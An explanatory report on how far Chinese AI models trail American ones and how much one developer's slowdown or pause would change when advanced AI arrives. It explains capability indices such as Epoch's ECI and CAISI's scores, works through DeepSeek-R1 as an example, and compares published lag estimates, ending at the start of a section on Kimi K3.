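# How Far Chinese AI Trails American AI, and How Much One Developer Changes When Advanced AI Arrives

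## What do the US–China gap and one developer's effect on timing mean?

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and the US–China gap is how far Chinese companies trail them, usually stated in months. One developer's effect on timing is how much later an advanced capability would arrive if that company were not working towards it. Both matter because, when someone asks an AI developer to slow down or stop, executives and politicians often reply that others would soon build the same thing anyway.

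Whether the reply is a good one depends on how soon a rival would get there. A company that stops when its rival is three weeks behind gives the world three more weeks and loses its say in what happens next, but if the rival is three years behind, stopping gives the world much more time. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thought in terms of time when he said of the American lead over China that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that writes about AI risk. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

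Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, accepts much of this. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself "absolutely correct". Yet by the autumn of 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities while still training new models. He wrote that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, but that if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes this passage. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

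### Models, tests, chips and developers

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training on text and other data. The models discussed here are general-purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts.

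People disagree about which of these count as "frontier models". According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), some authors define the term by capability relative to other models, some governments define it by the computing power used in training, and some critics think it is hype. The commitments that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit applied to general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power, so that the definition moves as models improve. This report also defines the frontier by capability, as the highest level that any released model has reached at a given date.

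The usual measure of capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them statistically into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag is the gap expressed as time rather than as points on such a scale. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's present capability. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. For example, in June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, answered that it "won't take that long". Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry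 hard* reports the exchange.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. They often measure it in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A developer's compute depends above all on how many advanced chips it can get. In a policy paper on the two countries' prospects to 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a closed-weight model as one whose parameters the developer keeps, so that outsiders cannot freely copy it. They can use it only through the developer's own service or a partner's. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American companies generally keep theirs private.

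Those American companies are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch them, but this was before Google released several new Gemini models in October and November. The Chinese companies include large technology groups with other sources of income, which are Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent (Hunyuan) and ByteDance. The others are smaller companies that depend on their models for income: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

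### Ahead in what?

People can disagree about how far China trails because they are comparing different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers compute, models and applications separately, which is useful because the size of the American advantage varies among them.

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American labs have only about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Both figures can be right because Chinese companies buy American chips, smuggle them, and rent time on them in data centres abroad, so they use far more computing power than China produces.

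The size of the gap in adoption also depends on how it is measured. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many a week. China's six leading AI companies together earn around a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet Chinese open-weight models are popular worldwide, including in the United States, because anyone can build on them for free. Someone who cares which country's software the world runs on could reasonably see a much closer contest than someone who looks at revenue.

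According to ChinaTalk's article, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. Comparing release dates would therefore understate the American lead. The article adds two months to the lead to account for this, but that figure is a personal estimate.

Qian complains that people in the American debate conflate all of these, along with talent, electricity and data. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and commentators cite this as a sign that it will win. Qian replies that electricity does not remove the shortage of advanced chips and memory, so China could not turn the extra power into better models during a slowdown lasting some months. She makes similar arguments about talent and data. Some are more convincing than others, since trends in where researchers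 choose to work could matter over several years, even if not over the short period she has in mind. But she is right that an advantage in an input is not yet an advantage in capability. From here on, "the gap" means the difference in capability between released models, unless stated otherwise.

### One developer's effect, defined

A developer's counterfactual effect on timing is the date a stated capability would arrive without that developer's work, minus the date it arrives with that work. If a capability arrives in January 2028 but would have arrived in April 2028 without company A, A's effect is three months. The effect could also be negative, since a company that persuaded its rivals or a legislature to slow down might delay the capability.

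The lag and the counterfactual effect are easy to confuse because both are differences between two dates. A backward-looking lag is the time between an American model reaching some score and a Chinese model reaching it, and both dates are on record. The counterfactual effect involves at least one date from a hypothetical world, which nobody will ever observe. Researchers can therefore measure the lag again with each new model, but they have to estimate one company's effect mostly by modeling how labs make progress.

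The phrase "without the developer's work" is also ambiguous. People use it for at least four situations, and an estimate made for one can be badly wrong for another.

One comparison is with a world in which Anthropic never existed. Amodei (2026) uses it to defend the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes Anthropic's aim as making the overall risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist". This comparison covers years, so it has to remove the company's published methods, the products that attracted investors, and whatever its rivals did in response. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His critic Mowshowitz (2026) argues more harshly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself. But without Anthropic, Amodei and his colleagues would presumably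 have done similar work for somebody else, since he had been in AI since 2014, well before he helped to found the company.

A company that closes now is a different case, because its past contributions would remain. Rivals have already read its papers and copied what they could. Only part of its future work would be lost, since other companies could hire its employees and buy its chips. American companies are short of computing power (Amazon expects to be unable to meet its customers' demand this year or next), so competitors would probably take over much of the closed company's capacity and progress somewhat faster than before.

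The company could also pause for some months. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. A company that pauses keeps its staff, chips and unpublished ideas. Its next model may be delayed by less than the length of the pause if it continues other research in the meantime, or by more if it moves people off that research.

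Finally, a company can keep building and withhold release. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also doing this, having put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse. This delays the public's access to new capabilities but not their development inside the company. ChinaTalk's article does not count this as pacing, because capabilities grow just as fast. *America First*, a newsletter post of August 2026, likewise distinguishes how fast companies release new capabilities from how fast they progress internally.

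### Arrival of what, and where?

None of these four questions can be answered without naming a capability. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" would greatly reduce the risk, but no test can detect when a model is "critical". Two more definite thresholds are a model as strong as Fable and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its own successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's AI cannot do this but may be able to in the near future. An American company has already built Fable, so no developer can now change when a model that strong first arrived, and only the date of its arrival in China remains open. For full recursive self-improvement, both dates are still open.

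The arrival date also depends on where the capability has to arrive. First arrival anywhere is the date the first lab in the world reaches the threshold, and arrival in China is the date the first Chinese lab does. One company's decision can move these dates by different amounts. Suppose that American lab A would reach some threshold in January 2028, American lab B in April, and the best Chinese lab in August, and that each lab releases its model immediately.

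| What lab A does | First arrival anywhere | Arrival in China |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as planned | January | August |
| Closes, and no other lab's date changes | April (3 months later) | August (no change) |
| Closes, and lab B speeds up by a month with A's staff and chips | March (2 months later) | August (no change) |
| Closes, and the Chinese lab loses two months because it had been learning from A's models | April (3 months later) | October (2 months later) |
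| Pauses, and finishes six weeks late | Mid-February (6 weeks later) | August, or somewhat later if the Chinese lab learns from A |
| Finishes on time but withholds release until June | January inside lab A; April for the public | August, or somewhat later if the Chinese lab learns from A |

China does not come first in any row, because lab B is still there. Amodei describes the American labs as rarely more than a few months apart, and closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors, so it is normally another American lab that limits how much one American lab can change when advanced AI first arrives. The US–China gap becomes the limit only when all the American labs slow down together, which is the situation Amodei warns about. Using China's lag to argue that Anthropic alone, or OpenAI alone, must not stop confuses the effect of one lab stopping with the effect of all the American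 labs slowing down.

### Why the lag does not give the effect

The lag between Chinese and American models arose while American labs were ahead and Chinese labs were learning from them. We therefore can't assume that China would reach a given capability that many months after the American date, whatever the Americans do next. The same problem applies to the common intuition, described in ChinaTalk's article, that if the United States slowed, China would go on at more or less the same rate until it took the lead.

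The article compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and keeps up with less effort. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They can also wait until an American lab has shown that a method works, or until training materials have become cheaper. The article therefore defines the gap China would face on its own as the measured lag plus X, where X is whatever China gains from American advances. If X is zero, China's date does not change when the United States slows down, and the intuition is correct. If X is large, China's date moves too. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) concludes that anyone thinking about pacing should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part,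 which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled compute, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers.

Even a good estimate of X would not show how much one company contributes, because X describes dependence on American AI as a whole. If Anthropic closed, Chinese labs could no longer distil from new versions of Claude, but they could still distil from OpenAI's models. They would be worse off only to the extent that the new Claude would have been better than the best remaining American model. They would also still have smuggled chips and rented data centres. A Chinese lab could therefore depend heavily on the American industry but very little on any one company in it, unless that company was far ahead of the others or much easier to copy.

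## How are test scores turned into a lag in months?

To turn test scores into a lag, analysts first combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one ability score, then work out when the leading country's models reached that score. Their choices in both steps can change the estimated lag by several months, even with the same data.

### One ability score from many benchmarks

Averaging a model's percentages would not work well, because companies test their models on different benchmarks and because benchmarks become too easy as models improve. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models reach the top of a typical benchmark within one to three years. A model that scores 90% on an old test may well be weaker than one that scores 30% on a new one.

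Exam designers have the same problem when students sit different papers. They use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and they estimate both from the same results. ECI carries this over to AI, with AI models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability, C, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D. Each benchmark also has a slope, a. The formula that connects them is:

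expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to get half the marks. The slope determines how fast the score rises as models improve.

Suppose a benchmark has an invented difficulty of 140 and an invented slope of 0.2. The formula gives a model at 135 a score of 27%, a model at 145 a score of 73% and a model at 155 a score of 95%. With a slope of 0.5, a model at 145 would already get 92%, and the benchmark would soon be useless for separating strong models. Benchmarks with shallower slopes stay useful for longer, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that when questions vary widely in difficulty, only a few test any one level, so the measurement at that level is noisy.

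Running the formula backwards converts a score into a capability. On the invented benchmark, a score of 73% gives a capability of 145. But different benchmarks will usually give different capabilities for the same model, and nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance. So a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores. In one edition of the index, this gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini an ECI of about 142. The model scored 78% on a set of problems in the style of a school mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. A single capability can explain both scores if the first benchmark's difficulty is below 142 and the second's is above it.

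Model strength and benchmark difficulty are defined in terms of each other, but the fit can estimate both because different models share some benchmarks. If model A was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3, then benchmark 2 connects them. With enough such links, the fit can compare even models that have no benchmark in common, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

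The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixed two scores, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. All the other scores can change when new results come in. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025 and 146.5 in the September 2026 edition, although the model had not changed.

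ECI also assumes that a single number is enough to describe a model's ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four separate skills instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent. A model's lag can also vary by skill. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, matched the best American model at writing fast code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, however, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. An ECI lag is a kind of average over such differences.

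### How CAISI's scale differs

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese company's flagship model of April 2026, it also used IRT, but on single tasks rather than whole benchmarks. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

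p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This formula has no slope, which means CAISI assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

A difference in score between two models therefore has the same effect on the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on every task. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples those odds. V4 Pro has 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1260. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. An ECI point doesn't change the odds by a fixed factor, because the same difference in capability raises them a lot on a steep benchmark and only a little on a shallow one.

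The data differ as well. ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and few models have taken all of them. CAISI runs the tests itself and gives each model the same supporting software and length limits. Its chart of the gap uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with equal weight for five fields (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and for each benchmark within a field. ECI depends less on hand-chosen weights, though someone still has to decide which benchmarks to include.

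Both formulas use odds, so a small gap between near-perfect scores can count about as much as a large gap between middling ones. On one of CAISI's mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. Those scores are odds of 24 to 1 and 99 to 1, a fourfold difference. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, which is only a slightly larger difference in odds. The contest result is less reliable, though, because one or two extra mistakes on a short exam would change the odds a great deal.

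### From a score to a date

Once every model is on one scale, analysts can convert scores into a lag. Published figures usually give the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader had the follower's current score. They use this measure because a forward-looking lag would require a forecast of when the follower will catch up.

The backward-looking lag is hard to measure exactly because companies release models every few weeks or months, so the follower's score rarely equals that of a leading model. Counting from the release of the nearest leading model that scored below the follower gives a longer lag than counting from the nearest one that scored above it. An analyst can interpolate between the two release dates by assuming that the leader improved at a steady rate between them.

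Strictly, the model above is the one that fits the definition, because it was the first released model to be at least as good as the follower's. But its developer had probably reached the follower's level some time before the release, so a date inside the bracket is usually a better guess. (Models that companies never release are a further problem.)

The remaining method is to fit one trend line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, then measure the time between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it reflects longer-term progress and shows whether the gap is growing, but says it depends on the choice of line and hides sudden changes. For Kimi K3, the bracket was 4.4 to 5.3 months and the trend lines gave 6.1 months, presumably because K3 was better than the line through earlier Chinese models predicted.

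For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model to date and counts back to the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. Epoch's seven-month average covers all days, so it includes the long waits between Chinese releases, which an average over release days would leave out.

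### DeepSeek-R1 as a worked example

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The leading American models on either side of it in score were OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, and o1, released on 17 December 2024. The lag is 130 days (4.3 months) counting from o1-mini and 34 days (1.1 months) counting from o1.

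To interpolate, we need all three scores from the same edition of the index. Epoch AI published a set based on its data of 1 September 2026, with o1-mini at 136.64, R1 at 139.72 and o1 at 142.67. R1 is 3.08 points above o1-mini, which is 51% of the 6.03-point gap between o1-mini and o1. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1 96 days apart, and 51% of that is 49 days. On this estimate, the American frontier reached R1's level around 31 October 2024, 81 days, or 2.7 months, before R1 came out.

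The scores in the December 2025 edition are slightly lower (136.44, 139.33 and 142.28) but also give 2.7 months. Taking R1's score from the older edition and the other two from the newer one would give 2.9 months. That error is small, but mixing editions could cause a serious error with other models. In December 2025 the index gave the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3 a single score of 136.5. By September 2026 it had separate scores for them, and the older version's was down to 133.1. At the recent pace of the frontier, that 3.4-point drop equals almost three months of progress.

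We can also compare R1 with Epoch's trend line through the leading reasoning models, all of them American. The line reaches R1's score around 14 November 2024, which gives a lag of 2.2 months.

| Method | When American models had R1's score | Lag on 20 January 2025 | Range from R1's score interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest model below (o1-mini) | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months | unchanged |
| Nearest model above (o1) | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months | unchanged |
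| Interpolation, September 2026 edition | about 31 October 2024 | 2.7 months | 2.1 to 3.9 months |
| Interpolation, December 2025 edition | about 30 October 2024 | 2.7 months | 1.7 to 4.0 months |
| American trend line, September 2026 edition | about 14 November 2024 | 2.2 months | 1.3 to 4.3 months |

The last column comes from applying the same calculation to the ends of R1's 90% score interval, which runs from 137.29 to 140.81 in the September 2026 edition. A true score of 137.29 would put R1 just above o1-mini and 3.9 months behind, while 140.81 would put it closer to o1 and 2.1 months behind. The bracket does not change, because the whole interval lies between the two American scores.

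These ranges are still too narrow, since the American scores are uncertain too. The interval for o1-mini, 132.97 to 138.02, overlaps with R1's, so we can't be sure that R1 was the better model. Moving o1-mini to either end of its interval, with the other scores unchanged, gives lags of 2.1 and 3.1 months. Combining the worst case for every score would be a mistake, because one fit produces all the scores and their errors are related. It would be better to recompute the lag in each of the 500 resampled versions of the index that Epoch uses to put intervals on its trend lines. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a harder case than R1, because its 90% interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, which covers more than a year of progress at recent speeds.

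Epoch's written rule gives yet another answer, 1.1 months. When R1 was released, the leading American model was o1, which scored almost three points higher, and the last time the leader had been no better than R1 was the day before o1 came out. But the smallest gap Epoch reports for the period since 2023 is four months, so its actual calculation must differ from the written rule. It may count from the release of the model that the Chinese one has caught up with. For R1, that model would be o1-mini and the lag would be 4.3 months, which is at least consistent with the reported minimum.

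Trend lines can produce much larger errors. Epoch fits separate lines for reasoning and other models because frontier scores jumped when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. The line for non-reasoning models, if extended, would not reach R1's score until about October 2025, which would make R1 appear nine months ahead of the United States. That estimate is clearly wrong, and it shows why a trend-based lag is hard to interpret soon after a new method has changed the pace.

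### Why the same score gap can be fewer months

Suppose that the leader has been improving at a steady rate. The backward-looking lag is then the difference in score divided by the leader's speed:

lag in months = 12 × difference in points / leader's points per year

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year afterwards. The same seven-point gap would therefore be a lag of about ten months at the earlier rate and 5.4 months at the later one. Epoch's 90% interval for the later rate is 13 to 18 points a year, so the 5.4-month lag could be anywhere from 4.7 to 6.5 months.

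The lag in months can therefore shrink just because the leader has sped up, even if the follower's models are no closer to the leader's in score. A follower that stays seven months behind while the leader accelerates from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year falls further behind in score, from 4.8 points to 9. Someone worried about what the stronger model can do that the weaker one can't should look at the gap in points as well as the lag in months.

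The conversion breaks down when the frontier barely moves. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and the model that overtook it, Claude 3 Opus, was only 0.3 points better in the September 2026 edition. Between those two models, a tenth of a point corresponds to 3.6 months, compared with about a day and a half between o1-mini and o1. If a Chinese model's score fell between GPT-4's and Claude 3 Opus's, the bracket would be almost a year wide. Interpolation would not help, because the scores are uncertain by several points.

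### Counting forwards

The forward-looking lag depends on the follower's speed, so it equals the backward-looking lag only if the follower now improves as fast as the leader did over the same stretch. After R1's release, Chinese models came within a point of o1 on 28 May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1, and first beat it on 25 July, when Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3. Counted from R1's release, the forward-looking lag was therefore 4.2 months if coming within a point counts as catching up, and 6.1 months if the follower has to beat o1. Interpolation had put R1 only 2.7 months behind on the day it came out. R1 was a big jump for a Chinese model, and the next improvement took some time.

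For 2026 models, the forward-looking lag is still a forecast. scaling01 extended the trend line of the best Chinese models and found that it would reach 161, the estimated ECI of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, around 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic launched the model on 7 April 2026 (90% range 8.7 to 14.4 months), but under eight months after Kimi K3 came out. Forecasts that count from different dates can therefore seem to disagree about Chinese progress even when they don't. Trend lines through only Moonshot's models or only Z.ai's give a lag of eight to nine months from the Mythos launch. The 90% range allows for uncertainty about the position of the Chinese line, but not for a change in its slope like the one in the American line in September 2024.

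## How many months behind have Chinese models been?

Most published estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Few organisations measure the gap themselves. Epoch AI has measured it for the years since 2023. CAISI has matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to older American models, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does the same for GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart, has made the same kind of comparison for hacking skills, and Clark (2026) reports its figures in *Import AI 465*. The main sources for the last months of 2026 are Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which reports figures from Epoch and the browser maker Mozilla, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

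| Who and when | Models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model on each day | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AISI, for most of 2025, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, about level with GPT-5 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
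| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, about level with GPT-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months, going by release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 between trend lines |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 between trend lines; 8.6 to 11 looking forward |
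| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | Not stated | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

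### Epoch's average of seven months

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from an American company. Epoch AI leaves out the first American model and the first Chinese model in its data, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to be at the true frontier.

The 14-month maximum is the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the first higher score by a Chinese model, in May 2024. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for an unusually long time, about a year, while the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Because the top score hardly rose during GPT-4's year, a Chinese model that scored only slightly below GPT-4 in early 2024 was still about a year behind. This long gap also raises the seven-month average.

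Epoch's scores from December 2025 also show the lag through that year. The table gives the lag of five Chinese models on the day each came out, interpolated between the American releases on either side.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 2.7 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 | 5.6 months |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | About 3.5 months |
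| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | About 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 | About 8 months |

The last two models scored slightly lower than Qwen3, so they did not advance the Chinese frontier. China's lag therefore kept growing from July and reached almost nine months by the end of December, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April. A measurement in late July would have shown less than half the lag of one taken at New Year, although Chinese labs kept releasing models in between. The scores are also uncertain, and Kimi K2 Thinking's 90% interval alone is consistent with a lag of 5.7 to 9.7 months.

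In late November 2026, the data on Epoch's page about the US–China gap still ended in December 2025. The seven months that commentators cite as the current gap is therefore an average for 2023 to 2025.

In Epoch AI's newer figures, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough guide to the Chinese lag. But at the 15.5 points a year that Epoch estimated for the period up to the end of 2025, an eight-point gap would be a lag of about six months. A four-month lag would mean the frontier was moving at 24 points a year. The leaders may have sped up in early 2026, or Epoch's rule of treating scores within a point as equal may have shortened the lag. Either way, four months in 2026 is probably at least as large a gap in capability as six months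 was in 2025.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, gave no estimate of the gap in months. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

By Epoch's December 2025 scores, DeepSeek V3.1 was about ten months behind when it came out in August 2025, or seven if its true score was at the top of its interval. But Alibaba had released the much stronger Qwen3 a month earlier, so an evaluation of DeepSeek alone, even an accurate one, was likely to overstate how far behind China was.

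In December 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. On all three tests of working through hacking or programming tasks by itself, it scored lower than Anthropic's Opus 4, which had come out five and a half months before it. It was therefore more than five and a half months behind on those skills. It did beat Opus 4 on two mathematics contests and a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI did not give a single figure for the overall gap, which would depend on how much weight the analyst gave each skill.

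It did so for the first time on 1 May 2026, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old, and its trend lines for the two countries were also about eight months apart. DeepSeek's technical report had suggested a much smaller lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

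The estimates of two months and eight differ because they rely on different tests. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the overall suite beforehand, so it could not pick the tests on which V4 Pro happened to do badly. As far as anyone knows, DeepSeek had no access to two of them: PortBench, which CAISI built, and the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench against 60% for Opus 4.6, and 46% on ARC-AGI-2 against 63%. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics contests and FrontierScience, all of which are public.

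The statistical error is small by comparison. CAISI's 95% interval for V4 Pro extends 28 points either way on its scale. American models gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, so 28 points is less than a month of progress at that rate.

The study is more open to criticism over its tests. Three of the nine account for most of V4 Pro's deficit, and CAISI partly estimated one of those three scores, on its hacking benchmark, from a subset of the tasks. CAISI gave every field equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only reasoning test, counted as much as the three mathematics contests together. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of it. CAISI is also part of a government department whose head had already declared that American AI was winning.

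CAISI had taken some precautions against these objections. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced the company's published score on one benchmark to check that it had set the model up properly. Its estimate also has some support from outside the US government. Clark reports that UK AISI's hacking tests placed V4 Pro somewhere between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which means a lag of roughly five to eight months. CAISI's figure is at the upper end of that range, and neither institute's result is compatible with a lag of two months.

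### GLM-5.2 and the smaller lag of June 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and claimed that its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than three weeks earlier, so the claim implied a lag of weeks. CAISI instead judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. For hacking, CAISI judged it similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which implies a lag of about four months.

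Some of China's apparent two-month gain between April and June may come from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI published scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on eight benchmarks. On seven of them, the two models were within about two percentage points of each other, and the differences could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on the eighth, the hacking benchmark on which V4 Pro's score was partly an estimate. The July evaluation also covers four fields instead of five, leaving out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly.

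The July report made CAISI's method easier to check. It describes each benchmark, gives error margins for every score and explains how CAISI drew the trend lines, which start with o1 because leading models began to reason at length with its release. It also reports that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied, which shows that small testing choices can affect the results.

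UK AISI's figures point the same way as CAISI's. A UK AISI study that Clark quotes found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On a longer exercise, which requires a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

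### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

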